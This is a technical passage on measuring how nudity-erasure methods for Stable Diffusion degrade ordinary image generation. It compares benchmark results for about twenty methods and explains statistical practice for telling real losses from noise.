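It is feasible to test properly how well a model writes text after ordinary erasure. ESD doesn't run on Stable Diffusion 3 because ESD relies on a different noise schedule. But Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, ran UCE, RECE and SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 to measure how well these methods remove unsafe content. A tester could give the same erased models the ToxicBench templates with a few hundred harmless words.

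### Which body parts disappear

Chen and colleagues test whether erasing nudity also removes other parts of the body, using a measure called the Genital Ratio Difference (GRD). They run NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on the images from the base model and the erased one. The erasure proportion for a group of body parts is

$$EP = \frac{N_{\text{origin}} - N}{N_{\text{origin}}}$$

where $N_{\text{origin}}$ is the number of detections in the base model's images and $N$ the number in the erased model's. GRD compares the genital group, which here includes breasts and buttocks, with other parts such as feet, armpits and bellies:

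$$GRD = EP_{\text{genital}} - EP_{\text{other}}$$

A high GRD means the erasure concentrated on the parts it was meant to remove. Medium-strength SLD has the highest GRD of the 13 settings that Chen and colleagues tested, at 12.03%, followed by ESD-x (10.33%) and AdvUnlearn (10.10%). SLD's GRD falls to 5.98% and then 3.81% at higher strengths. SalUn has the lowest, at −6.38%, so it removed a larger share of the feet, armpits and bellies than of the genital regions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SalUn's training on unsafe images, which they say leads it to associate the whole body with nudity.

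GRD has several weaknesses as a measure of damage. It doesn't show how much a method removed, because removing 80% of one group and 70% of the other gives the same GRD as removing 10% and 0%. A low GRD can also be harmless. If an erased model responds to a request for a nude by drawing someone in a winter coat, the coat covers the belly and armpits along with everything else, but the person may still be well drawn. Conversely, AdvUnlearn has one of the best GRDs even though it leaves objects out and has a very low ImageReward score. The most serious weakness is that GRD doesn't measure malformed hands and limbs, because NudeNet detects whether a foot is exposed, not whether it has five toes.

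NudeNet is also unreliable on the kind of images that erased models produce. *VisualErase* reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from an erased model under attack, but a stricter check, which combines NudeNet with two questions to a vision-language model, found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. The false alarms included blurred patches, male torsos, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets. On a set of labelled images, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images, so a few of the 36 could still have been explicit.

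Kil and colleagues also found the reverse error. When strong guidance reduces an image to noise, NudeNet detects no body parts and the image counts as safe. Garbled bodies can therefore make an erasure look worse or better than it is, and both errors affect GRD.

### Images with no person in them

A model can also avoid producing nudity by leaving people out of its images. Kil and colleagues measure this with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which sorts each image into one of four classes. For nudity, these are full nudity, partial nudity, a safe image of a person, and "not relevant", meaning the image contains no human figure. The table gives the share of images with no person for three sets of prompts that other researchers designed to make protected models produce nudity. It also gives how often NudeNet flagged the Ring-A-Bell images as unsafe. EBSG is Kil and colleagues' own method,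 which steers parts of the image towards safe alternatives during sampling.

| Model | No person, Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | No person, P4DN (151 prompts) | No person, MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | Flagged by NudeNet, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 63.3% |
| UCE | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| ESD | 7.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 35.4% |
| SLD (maximum strength) | 11.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 49.4% |
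| SAFREE | 5.1% | 7.9% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| RECE | 45.6% | 28.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| EBSG | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 11.4% |

On Ring-A-Bell, RECE and SAFREE are equally safe as measured by NudeNet, but RECE left the person out of 36 of the 79 images, while SAFREE did so in only four.

The "not relevant" class is the most reliable part of this test. In a check covering nudity and seven other kinds of content, human raters agreed with all 79 of the model's "not relevant" labels, but with only 32 of its 85 labels for full violations. The model missed only four images that the raters considered "not relevant".

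An image without a person in it isn't always ruined. Kil and colleagues looked at the "not relevant" images from some of their additional experiments with EBSG and found coherent pictures that had drifted from the requested scene. The rates also come from prompts that ask for nudity, often indirectly, so they don't measure how often an erased model leaves people out when the prompt is harmless. A tester can measure that by running the same classifier on harmless prompts about people, where every image without a person is a clear failure.

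### Harmless prompts about people

Komaei Koma and colleagues come closest to this. They took 200 nudity-related prompts from I2P and had ChatGPT rewrite each one without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They then scored how well each erased model's images matched the rewritten prompts, using BLIP-VQA, the question-answering model from T2I-CompBench++. The removal column is their measure of erasure on the original prompts.

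| Model | Nudity removed, original prompts | Score on rewritten prompts | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0% | 0.273 | |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.268 | −1.8% |
| RECELER | 95.0% | 0.262 | −4.0% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.248 | −9.2% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 0.242 | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.233 | −14.7% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.173 | −36.6% |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | 0.160 | −41.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.097 | −64.5% |
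| SalUn | 100% | 0.070 | −74.4% |

Some of these losses are far larger than the same methods' average losses on T2I-CompBench++, which are 5.7% for ResAlign-s, 16.6% for MACE and zero for ACE. This is probably because the rewritten prompts are closely related to the erased concept, while a prompt about a green bench and a red car is not. A tester who ran only T2I-CompBench++ would conclude that ResAlign-s is nearly harmless.

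Strong removal doesn't have to cause this damage. The two versions of ResAlign remove nudity equally well on these prompts, but the safety-focused one causes almost four times as much damage as the other. MACE removes less nudity than ESD but causes about four times as much damage.

Small differences in the table mean little. Scores for single images run from 0 to 1, and if their standard deviation is about 0.3, an average over 200 images has a standard error of about 0.02, or 8% of the base score. The losses for UCE and RECELER would then be indistinguishable from zero, but those for MACE and ResAlign-s would not.

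The score also doesn't show whether an erased model lost points because it left out the person, drew the wrong setting or followed only half of the prompt. Combining this test with the "no person" rate would separate the first cause from the others, but neither measure would detect a badly drawn hand.

### Malformed hands and limbs

The best available tool for finding faults in generated human bodies is probably the pair of detectors that Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) introduce in *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*. They collected 37,554 images of people from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and annotators drew boxes around the faults. Local faults are badly drawn faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs or feet. Global faults are missing or extra body parts, such as a third arm, unless something in the picture hides the part or the prompt specifies the anomaly. HADM-L detects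 local faults and HADM-G detects global ones. Both were also trained on many photographs of real people so that they would learn not to flag normal bodies.

The detectors' accuracy varies between body parts. Wang and colleagues use AP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. HADM-L scores 74.5 on hands, which account for about two thirds of the local faults, but only 28.1 on legs. HADM-G is weaker, averaging 23.9. It scores 42.9 on extra hands and 0 on missing ones, although the test set contained only two missing hands. A tester should therefore rely mainly on the hand results. The detectors were not trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Wang and colleagues included that model in their tests on unfamiliar generators and report that the detectors generalise well.

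Simpler substitutes did badly when Wang and colleagues tested whether they could rank images with body faults below those without. HPS v2 and ImageReward did worse than guessing, although reward models are fairly good at choosing the less defective of two images. The difference may be that Wang and colleagues ranked images from many different prompts, whose reward scores aren't comparable. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6 did reasonably well on images from DALL-E 2 but were close to guessing on those from the newer generators. A current model may do better than these 2024 ones, but it would need checking against human ratings first.

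None of the erasure studies described so far appears to have used HADM or anything like it, so we still don't know whether erasing nudity makes the hands of people in generated images worse. A tester could check by generating images from the rewritten I2P prompts with the base and erased models and running HADM on both sets.

The fault rate should be calculated only over images that contain a person. Suppose the base model draws a person in 900 of 1,000 images, and 450 of those have a malformed hand. The erased model draws a person in only 600 of 1,000, and 360 of those have a malformed hand. Among images with a person, the fault rate rises from 50% to 60%. Counted over all images, it falls from 45% to 36%, which looks like an improvement only because the erased model draws fewer people.

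Tests of human bodies may also have a floor effect, as with written text. About 70% of the images in Wang and colleagues' test set had at least one body fault, and those images came from unedited models newer or stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.4. If nearly all of the base model's hands are already malformed, an erasure can't raise the rate of malformed hands much. In that case, the tester will need a newer base model or human raters who can judge how malformed each hand is.

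## Setting up the comparison and telling a loss from noise

Every test described so far subtracts the base model's score from the erased model's. The result reflects the damage from the erasure, but also any difference in how the tester ran the two models and random variation in the starting noise. Careful preparation removes most of the differences between runs, and simple statistics show how large a change the noise alone could produce.

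### The procedure

1. **Fix the settings.** Use the same sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size for both models. Yousaf and colleagues, for example, ran every method with the DDIM sampler, 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The code released with an erasure method may have other defaults. Stable Diffusion's usual software also includes a safety filter that replaces flagged images with black ones, so switch it off for both models.
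2. **Fix the seeds.** Calculate each image's seed from the prompt's number and the image's number, and use the same seeds for both models. Setting one seed at the start of the run is fragile, because skipping a single prompt changes the noise for every prompt after it.
3. **Rerun the base model** with these settings instead of copying its score from another paper.
4. **Remove the prompts that name the erased concept**, including synonyms, and score both models on the shortened list. Erasing "dog" removes GenEval's single-dog prompt and every pair that includes a dog. Erasing a painter's style removes nothing.
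5. **Generate the images and keep them.** GenEval uses four images per prompt and T2I-CompBench++ uses ten. *ReNO* (2024), which optimises the starting noise of fast image models, describes GenEval's four images as four seeds and reports their mean.
6. **Score each category separately**, and save the result for every image as well as the averages.
7. **Attach an interval** to each difference by resampling prompts, as explained below.
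8. **Report the difference in points as well as the ratio.** A fall from 0.033 to 0.020 is a loss of 38.5%, but it is also a loss of 1.3 points.

### Why the base model must be rerun

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is one published set of weights, so its GenEval scores should be about the same in every paper. The table converts three published sets of scores into counts of correct images. The last column is approximate because Ghosh and colleagues report their scores to only two decimal places.

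| Task | Images | Komaei Koma and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 320 | 296 | 314 | 314 |
| Two objects | 396 | 139 | 138 | 143 |
| Counting | 320 | 90 | 118 | 112 |
| Colours | 376 | 266 | 276 | 274 |
| Position | 400 | 13 | not reported | 4 |

The two 2026 papers report almost the same score for two objects but differ by 28 images on counting (0.281 against 0.369). Of the 12 methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured, only SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff lose more counting images than that.

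Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, or in the difference between two scores. If every image were an independent trial, the counting gap would be 2.4 standard errors and the single-object gap 3.4. Some setting probably differed, but we can't tell which because Komaei Koma and colleagues don't state their sampler, number of sampling steps or guidance scale.

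The measured loss depends heavily on the baseline. AdvUnlearn gets 83 counting images right in Komaei Koma and colleagues' test and 87 in Yousaf and colleagues', but it loses 7 images (8%) against the first paper's baseline and 31 (26%) against the second's. Comparing a score from one paper with the baseline from the other can make a small gain look like a large loss. UCE gets 92 counting images right in Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, two more than their base model, but 22% fewer than Yousaf and colleagues' baseline.

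Two papers' results can still disagree when both rerun the base model. MACE gets 96 two-object images right in one paper and 35 in the other, although the base model's scores differ by one image. The two teams probably tested different MACE weights or trained MACE differently, so a report also needs to identify the exact erased model.

### How large a chance difference can be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard errors for comparing two language models. The same formulas work for images that pass or fail. If the base model passes a share $p_B$ of its $n$ images and the erased model a share $p_E$ of its own, and all the images are independent, the standard error of the difference is

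$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n} + \frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

On GenEval's two-object task, UCE reduces the number of correct images from 139 to 106 out of 396, or from 0.351 to 0.268. The standard error of the difference is 0.033, so the loss of 0.083 is about 2.5 standard errors. The table repeats the calculation for two other entries in Komaei Koma and colleagues' results.

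| Method and task | Correct images, base → erased | Published change | Difference in points | 95% interval in points | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, position | 13 → 8 of 400 | −38.5% | −1.3 | −3.5 to +1.0 | 1.1 |
| UCE, two objects | 139 → 106 of 396 | −23.7% | −8.3 | −14.7 to −1.9 | 2.5 |
| SPM, counting | 90 → 99 of 320 | +10.0% | +2.8 | −4.3 to +9.9 | 0.8 |

The largest percentage in the table represents a difference of five images, which could easily be chance. The smaller percentage on two objects is much better evidence of damage. SPM's gain on counting could also be chance, as could the gain from 118 to 128 images that Yousaf and colleagues report for SLD.

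Even a difference of 2.5 standard errors is less convincing in a large table. Komaei Koma and colleagues report 60 GenEval comparisons (12 methods on five tasks). If no erasure had any effect, about three would still fall outside the 95% range by chance. UCE's two-object loss is less likely to be due to chance because the three published baselines for the task are close together and all 12 methods score below the baseline.

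### Repeated images and shared seeds

The calculation above treats the 400 position images as independent trials, but they come from 100 prompts with four images each, and some prompts are much harder than others. If Stable Diffusion almost never draws a toothbrush below a pizza, the fourth failure on that prompt adds little information to the first three. In the extreme case where all four images from a prompt always pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials and the standard error of each model's score doubles.

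Miller works through a milder case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance of a score, whereas asking four times as many independent questions would cut it by three quarters. The formula for independent trials would therefore understate the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. The understatement can be larger on real data. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

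Comparing two models on the same prompts has the opposite effect, because a prompt that is hard for the base model is usually hard for the erased one too. The difficulty largely cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. To take account of both effects, the tester first calculates the average difference for each prompt $p$ over its $K$ images, and then the standard error across the $P$ prompts:

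$$d_p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(s^{E}_{p,k} - s^{B}_{p,k}\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(d_p - \bar d\right)^2}$$

Here $s^{E}_{p,k}$ and $s^{B}_{p,k}$ are the erased and base models' scores for image $k$ of prompt $p$, and $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_p$.

Using the same seeds for both models can shrink the error further. Miller assumes that once the question is fixed, the two models' remaining random errors are independent, which is reasonable for language models. But a lightly edited image model often draws nearly the same picture as the base model from the same noise, so their random errors tend to be positively correlated.

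The standard error then depends on how many images change from right to wrong or back. UCE's net loss on two objects is 33 images. If 43 images went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error would be about 7 images instead of 13, and the loss would be 4.7 standard errors instead of 2.5. With unrelated seeds, about 171 images would change, and the earlier figure of 2.5 would be right. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report these counts. For the position task, the strongest evidence of a loss would be five images going from right to wrong and none going back. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so even that wouldn't be conclusive.

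Shared seeds help less with a heavy erasure like EraseDiff, whose images have little in common with the base model's. Its losses are still easy to detect because they are far larger than the noise.

The choice of seeds also affects the score. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *All Seeds Are Not Equal*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects in various scenes, with 480 images for each of five seeds. The seeds' accuracies were 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%, a spread that would occur by chance about one time in 8,000. On new kinds of object, the best seed still reached 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Their explanation is that a seed tends to fix the layout, and some seeds spread the objects out while others crowd them into a small area where some go missing. Using only well-performing seeds raised the same model's counting accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0% without changing its weights. This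 gain is as large as many of the losses in erasure papers.

Other image features also depend on the seed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that certain seeds consistently produce greyscale images, so those seeds would be poor choices for a colour test.

A tester should give each prompt its own seeds and use those seeds for both models. If every prompt started from the same noise pattern, all the images would share its peculiarities, and calculating the error across prompts wouldn't reveal this. GenEval's overall score usually varies little across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 according to Ghosh and colleagues. But that score averages six tasks, and the score for a single task varies more because it uses only about 14% to 18% of the images.

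### Intervals from resampling prompts

Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives an interval without a formula. For GenEval's counting task it works as follows:

1. Draw 80 prompts at random from the 80 in the task, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the images that both models generated for the drawn prompts, and calculate the difference between the models' scores.
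3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

The tester must resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's images together, because resampling single images would wrongly treat them as independent. For an overall score, the tester resamples prompts within each task separately and then averages the task scores.

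Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer. It is still convenient here because the same 10,000 draws also give intervals for ratios and overall scores. It works badly when almost no images pass. None of EraseDiff's position images are correct, so every draw gives a score of zero and the interval has zero width, even though the true pass rate could be above zero.

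If the interval is too wide, the tester can add images or prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, on a coding benchmark of 164 questions, averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. Adding images per prompt reduces noise in the same way, but the results still apply only to the prompts in the set. To add prompts, the tester can use GenEval's script, which generates new ones from its templates.

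A mixed-effects model can analyse the scores of a dozen erased models on the same prompts all at once, with a term for how hard each prompt is. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach. With only two models, its test for differences is equivalent to the paired test.

### Skills with too little room to fall

Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has floor effects on skills other than spelling. Yousaf and colleagues left out GenEval's position and attribute binding tasks because the base model does so badly on them. The next table shows how far each task's score would have to fall before the loss reached 1.96 standard errors, treating images as independent. The baseline scores come from Komaei Koma and colleagues, except the 0.07 for attribute binding, which comes from Ghosh and colleagues.

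| Task | Base model's correct images | Smallest loss that stands out | As a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 296 of 320 | 15 images | 5% |
| Colours | 266 of 376 | 26 images | 10% |
| Two objects | 139 of 396 | 26 images | 19% |
| Counting | 90 of 320 | 22 images | 24% |
| Attribute binding | 28 of 400 | 13 images | 46% |
| Position | 13 of 400 | 9 images | 69% |

An erased model could lose half of its ability to place objects, and the position task probably wouldn't detect it. Ghosh and colleagues' baseline for position is only about four correct images, so even a fall to zero would prove little. The thresholds in the table are also optimistic. If the true loss equalled the threshold, the test would detect it only about half the time, because chance would put the measured loss below the threshold the rest of the time.

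It helps to calculate the required sample size before generating any images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss on counting, a tester would need about 3,900 images per model instead of 320. Using the same seeds for both models would reduce this number by an amount that depends on how similar their images are.

Attribute binding is still worth testing, since a large loss would show in the score. But a small change in the score isn't evidence that the skill survived. For a fairer test, the tester can use colour prompts from T2I-CompBench++ or a base model that binds colours more often.

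Counting prompts can't show a loss from erasure if the base model already fails at them, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does with large numbers. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested it on prompts for 12, 20 and 30 objects. Changing the seed altered the number of objects about as much as changing the number in the prompt (an average change of 0.49 against 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, with one of the counting programs). When changing the number in the prompt altered the count, the larger number gave more objects only 41% of the time. T2I-CompBench++ avoids the problem by stopping at eight, but a tester who writes new prompts should check that the base model can follow them.

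### Averages of percentages

Percentages exaggerate changes from small baselines, and averaging the percentages makes this worse. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' table, UCE's five GenEval scores change by +0.3%, −23.7%, −1.9%, −38.5% and +2.2%. The average change is −12.3%, mostly because of position and two objects. Komaei Koma and colleagues instead average the scores before comparing them, which gives a loss of 4.1%. Their method is better, but it understates changes in categories with small baselines, so position has almost no effect on the result whatever happens to it. This is another reason to report each category.

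An average also depends on which tasks it includes. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an overall GenEval score of 0.42 over the six tasks in Ghosh and colleagues' table, 0.46 over the five in Komaei Koma and colleagues' and 0.61 over the four in Yousaf and colleagues'. Most of the difference comes from leaving out the hardest tasks.

Averages over methods have a similar problem. Komaei Koma and colleagues' row of averages for T2I-CompBench++ gives a loss of 41.4% on 2D spatial relations, but it leaves out RACE and the two versions of ResAlign. The average loss over all 17 methods is 37.7%. The GenEval row of averages doesn't match its table either. The 12 two-object scores average 0.204, a loss of 42%, but the row lists 0.222 and 37%.

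The average over methods also depends heavily on a few destructive ones. On 2D spatial relations, the median loss is 31%. The gap between average and median is wider on shape, where the 17 methods show an average loss of 7% but a median gain of 6%. Listing the results for each method is more useful than giving either the average or the median.

### The shape scores that went up

Of the 17 methods, 11 score higher than the base model on shape in T2I-CompBench++. Noise in the evaluator may explain part of this, but it should produce losses as often as gains. The baseline looks like a better explanation for why most scores rose.

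Komaei Koma and colleagues' base model scored 0.326 on shape. Huang and colleagues published 0.358 for the same model, and Yousaf and colleagues found 0.38. If we keep the 17 erased scores and change only the baseline, the number of apparent improvements falls quickly:

| Baseline for shape | Source | Methods that score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.326 | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 11 of 17 |
| 0.358 | Huang and colleagues | 4 of 17 |
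| 0.38 | Yousaf and colleagues | 1 of 17 |

Only RECE stays above all three baselines, at 0.387. Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.37 for RECE, so the two papers nearly agree on the erased model. One reports a gain of 18.5% and the other a loss of about 3%, almost entirely because their baselines differ.

The 11 gains are also not independent evidence, because every method is compared with the same base score. If that score is too low, all 17 changes shift upwards together. We can't tell from the table which paper's baseline is right, and mixing baselines from different papers isn't a sound way to measure a loss, for the reasons given earlier. But the gains are no larger than the differences between the papers' base scores for shape. The cause of those differences is unclear. The three base scores for numeracy lie within 0.005 of each other, so a general difference in settings would have to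 affect shape more than numeracy.

Komaei Koma and colleagues may still be right in their broader claim that shape survives erasure better than colour. Even against the highest baseline, ESD loses only 6% on shape, compared with 27% on colour. The simplest check for noise would be to run the base model with several sets of seeds. If its shape score moved by 0.03 or more between runs, most of the gains would be within the noise.

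### Checklist for a report

- The exact weights of the base model and the erased model, and the settings used for the erasure.
- The sampler, steps, guidance scale, image size and seeds, and whether both models shared them.
- The number of prompts and images in each category, and which prompts the tester removed.
- The base model's score from the same run, next to at least one published score for the same model.
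- For each category, both scores, the difference in points with a 95% interval, and the ratio.
- The number of images that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
- A warning beside any category where the base model almost always fails.
- Every category and method tested, including those with no measurable change.

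## Which erasure methods lose which skills

Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 papers on how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles ordinary prompts after nudity has been erased from it. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested 17 erasure methods on T2I-CompBench++ and 12 of those on GenEval. Yousaf and colleagues tested about half as many methods on more benchmarks, including TIFA. The results depend much more on the method than on the skill. Some erased models score almost the same as the base model, while others can no longer draw even a single named object. Models between these extremes most often lose the ability to put two objects in the same picture.

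### Seventeen methods after nudity erasure

The table lists the methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, ordered by average score on T2I-CompBench++. The first row gives the base model's scores, and the other rows give percentage changes from them. The second column is the share of nudity removed on 200 I2P prompts that tend to produce it. A dash means the team didn't run GenEval on that method.

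| Method | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++, average | Colour | 2D spatial | Numeracy | GenEval, average of five tasks | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (score) | 0% | 0.321 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.459 | 0.351 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | −2% | −22% | −4% | −4% | −24% |
| SPM | 59% | 0% | −3% | +7% | 0% | +1% | −8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | −2% | −31% | +1% | +2% | −2% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −3% | −9% | −11% | −3% | – | – |
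| FMN | 32% | −4% | −15% | −3% | −2% | −5% | −22% |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5% | −12% | −28% | −3% | – | – |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | −6% | −6% | −13% | −8% | – | – |
| RECELER | 95% | −7% | −19% | −23% | −4% | −4% | −27% |
| EAP | 93% | −7% | −9% | −40% | −5% | −9% | −25% |
| SAFREE | 93% | −8% | −9% | −31% | −2% | – | – |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | −27% | −26% | −10% | −11% | −32% |
| RACE | 84.5% | −15% | −25% | −36% | −20% | – | – |
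| MACE | 89.5% | −17% | −26% | −53% | −20% | −16% | −31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | −52% | −56% | −50% | −10% | −43% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48% | −66% | −76% | −51% | −70% | −90% |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63% | −71% | −98% | −81% | −97% | −99% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −97% | −100% | −90% | −97% | −99% |

UCE, SPM and ACE score within about 1% of the base model on T2I-CompBench++, but their averages include the doubtful gains in shape. Without shape, all three are about 1% below the base model. ACE and UCE also have large losses on 2D spatial relations, which barely affect their averages because the baseline score in that category is small. SPM has no such loss, but it left 41% of the nudity in place.

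The eight methods from ResAlign-u to ESD lose between 3% and 11% of their score. RACE and MACE lose a little more, and AdvUnlearn loses over a third.

SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff damage the model so badly that its images hardly depend on the prompt. When a GenEval prompt asks for a single object, the SalUn model draws it in 33% of images, and the Scissorhands and EraseDiff models draw it in about 5%. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that SalUn and Scissorhands often produce the same kind of background, such as a brick wall, whatever the seed. The differences between these models' colour, counting and position scores therefore mean little.

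### Two objects are harder to keep than one

The next table ranks the T2I-CompBench++ categories by average loss. It gives the published average (over only 14 of the methods), the average over all 17, and the median, which the collapsed models affect much less.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Published average | Average of all 17 methods | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial | −41.4% | −37.7% | −31.2% |
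| Colour | −29.4% | −26.5% | −15.2% |
| Texture | −26.0% | −23.5% | −13.7% |
| Numeracy | −22.9% | −20.7% | −4.6% |
| 3D spatial | −19.7% | −17.7% | −6.5% |
| Complex | −17.6% | −15.7% | −6.7% |
| Shape | −9.9% | −7.0% | +5.9% |
| Non-spatial | −6.6% | −5.8% | −1.6% |

2D spatial relations come out worst by all three calculations, and 16 of the 17 methods score below the base model on them. This pattern is more convincing than the one for shape because the three published baselines here range only from 0.11 to 0.12.

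The average loss in numeracy, by contrast, is over 20%, but half of the methods lose less than 5%. Most of the average comes from the four methods at the bottom of the first table, so a typical nudity erasure lowers this score only a little.

On GenEval, nine of the 12 methods draw a single named object almost as often as the base model, losing at most 3%. Seven of those nine lose between 22% and 43% on prompts for two objects. Yousaf and colleagues also found lower two-object scores, with drops of 14% for DES, 21% for RECE, 26% for SLD and 41% for AdvUnlearn. The score fell by 51% for STEREO, which edits the U-Net in two stages to resist adversarial prompts, and by 75% for MACE. The loss for DES is small enough to be chance, but the others are less likely to be.

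These missing objects complicate the claim that erasure damages attribute binding. Komaei Koma and colleagues base that claim on colour and texture scores, which come mostly from prompts with two objects and an attribute for each. If the prompt asks for a red car and a green bench, an image without the car loses most of its score even when the bench is green. For 11 of the 12 methods tested on both benchmarks, the colour loss on T2I-CompBench++ is smaller than the two-object loss on GenEval, so missing objects could account for all of the colour loss. The exception is AdvUnlearn, which loses 52% on colour and 43% on two objects.

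The comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different prompts. GenEval's attribute binding task would distinguish missing objects from wrong colours, but neither team ran it. The ability to colour a single object seems to survive erasure well. The median loss on GenEval's colour task is about 6%, and apart from the three collapsed models, only MACE loses more than 9%.

### Food, counting and activities in TIFA

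TIFA covers subjects that the other two benchmarks mostly leave out, such as what people are doing. The table shows Yousaf and colleagues' scores out of 100 for the larger categories and the average over the whole benchmark. SAGE, their own method, trains the text encoder as DES does but adds terms meant to preserve how prompts relate to each other.

| Model | Object | Animal or human | Colour | Food | Counting | Activity | Spatial | TIFA average |
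|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.9 | 82.8 | 79.9 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 52.9 | 76.3 |
| SAGE | 77.6 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 53.8 | 75.4 |
| RECE | 78.4 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 50.9 | 74.8 |
| SLD (medium strength) | 77.3 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 50.4 | 73.9 |
| DES | 73.2 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| STEREO | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 48.2 | 69.9 |
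| AdvUnlearn | 67.1 | 69.6 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| MACE | 62.9 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 62.6 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 58.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 46.1 | 43.7 | 60.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 59.0 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 60.1 |

The methods differ in which skills they damage most. AdvUnlearn loses 19 points on counting, more than any other method. MACE loses 29 points on food but only 8 on counting. DES's average falls by 4.7 points, or 6.2%, but it loses 13 points on food, which means nearly 120 more wrong answers on the 911 food questions. Food has no obvious connection to nudity, so this damage would be easy to overlook.

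TIFA's activity questions overlap with T2I-CompBench++'s non-spatial category, which covers actions like holding and wearing. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' results, MACE loses 3% in that category and AdvUnlearn 5%. On TIFA's activity questions they lose 21% and 27%. The non-spatial scores looked suspicious earlier because they seemed to be CLIP scores, and Yousaf and colleagues label that column "CLIPScore" in their own T2I-CompBench++ table. TIFA suggests that several erasures do make a model worse at showing people and animals doing things.

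For spatial relations, by contrast, the measured loss is smaller on TIFA than on T2I-CompBench++. AdvUnlearn loses 21% on TIFA's spatial questions and 56% on T2I-CompBench++'s 2D spatial relations, while MACE loses 10% and 53%. Two thirds of TIFA's questions are yes/no questions that wrong images can pass, so the same change in the images can lower the stricter 2D spatial score by a larger percentage.

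### One set of erased models on several benchmarks

Yousaf and colleagues also ran GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, so the benchmarks can be compared on the same erased models. The T2I-CompBench++ column is approximate because it is calculated from category scores with two decimal places. The attack column gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

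| Method | Attacks that succeed | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks | T2I-CompBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.6% | | | |
| SAGE | 1.2% | −1.2% | −1.6% | +1% |
| RECE | 18.1% | −2.0% | −7.6% | −7% |
| SLD (medium strength) | 59.8% | −3.1% | −3.9% | −6% |
| DES | 1.0% | −6.2% | −6.8% | −5% |
| STEREO | 2.5% | −8.4% | −23.2% | −12% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | −17.3% | −10.9% | −38% |
| MACE | 7.4% | −18.0% | −40.5% | −35% |
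| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | −20.4% | −35.0% | −24% |
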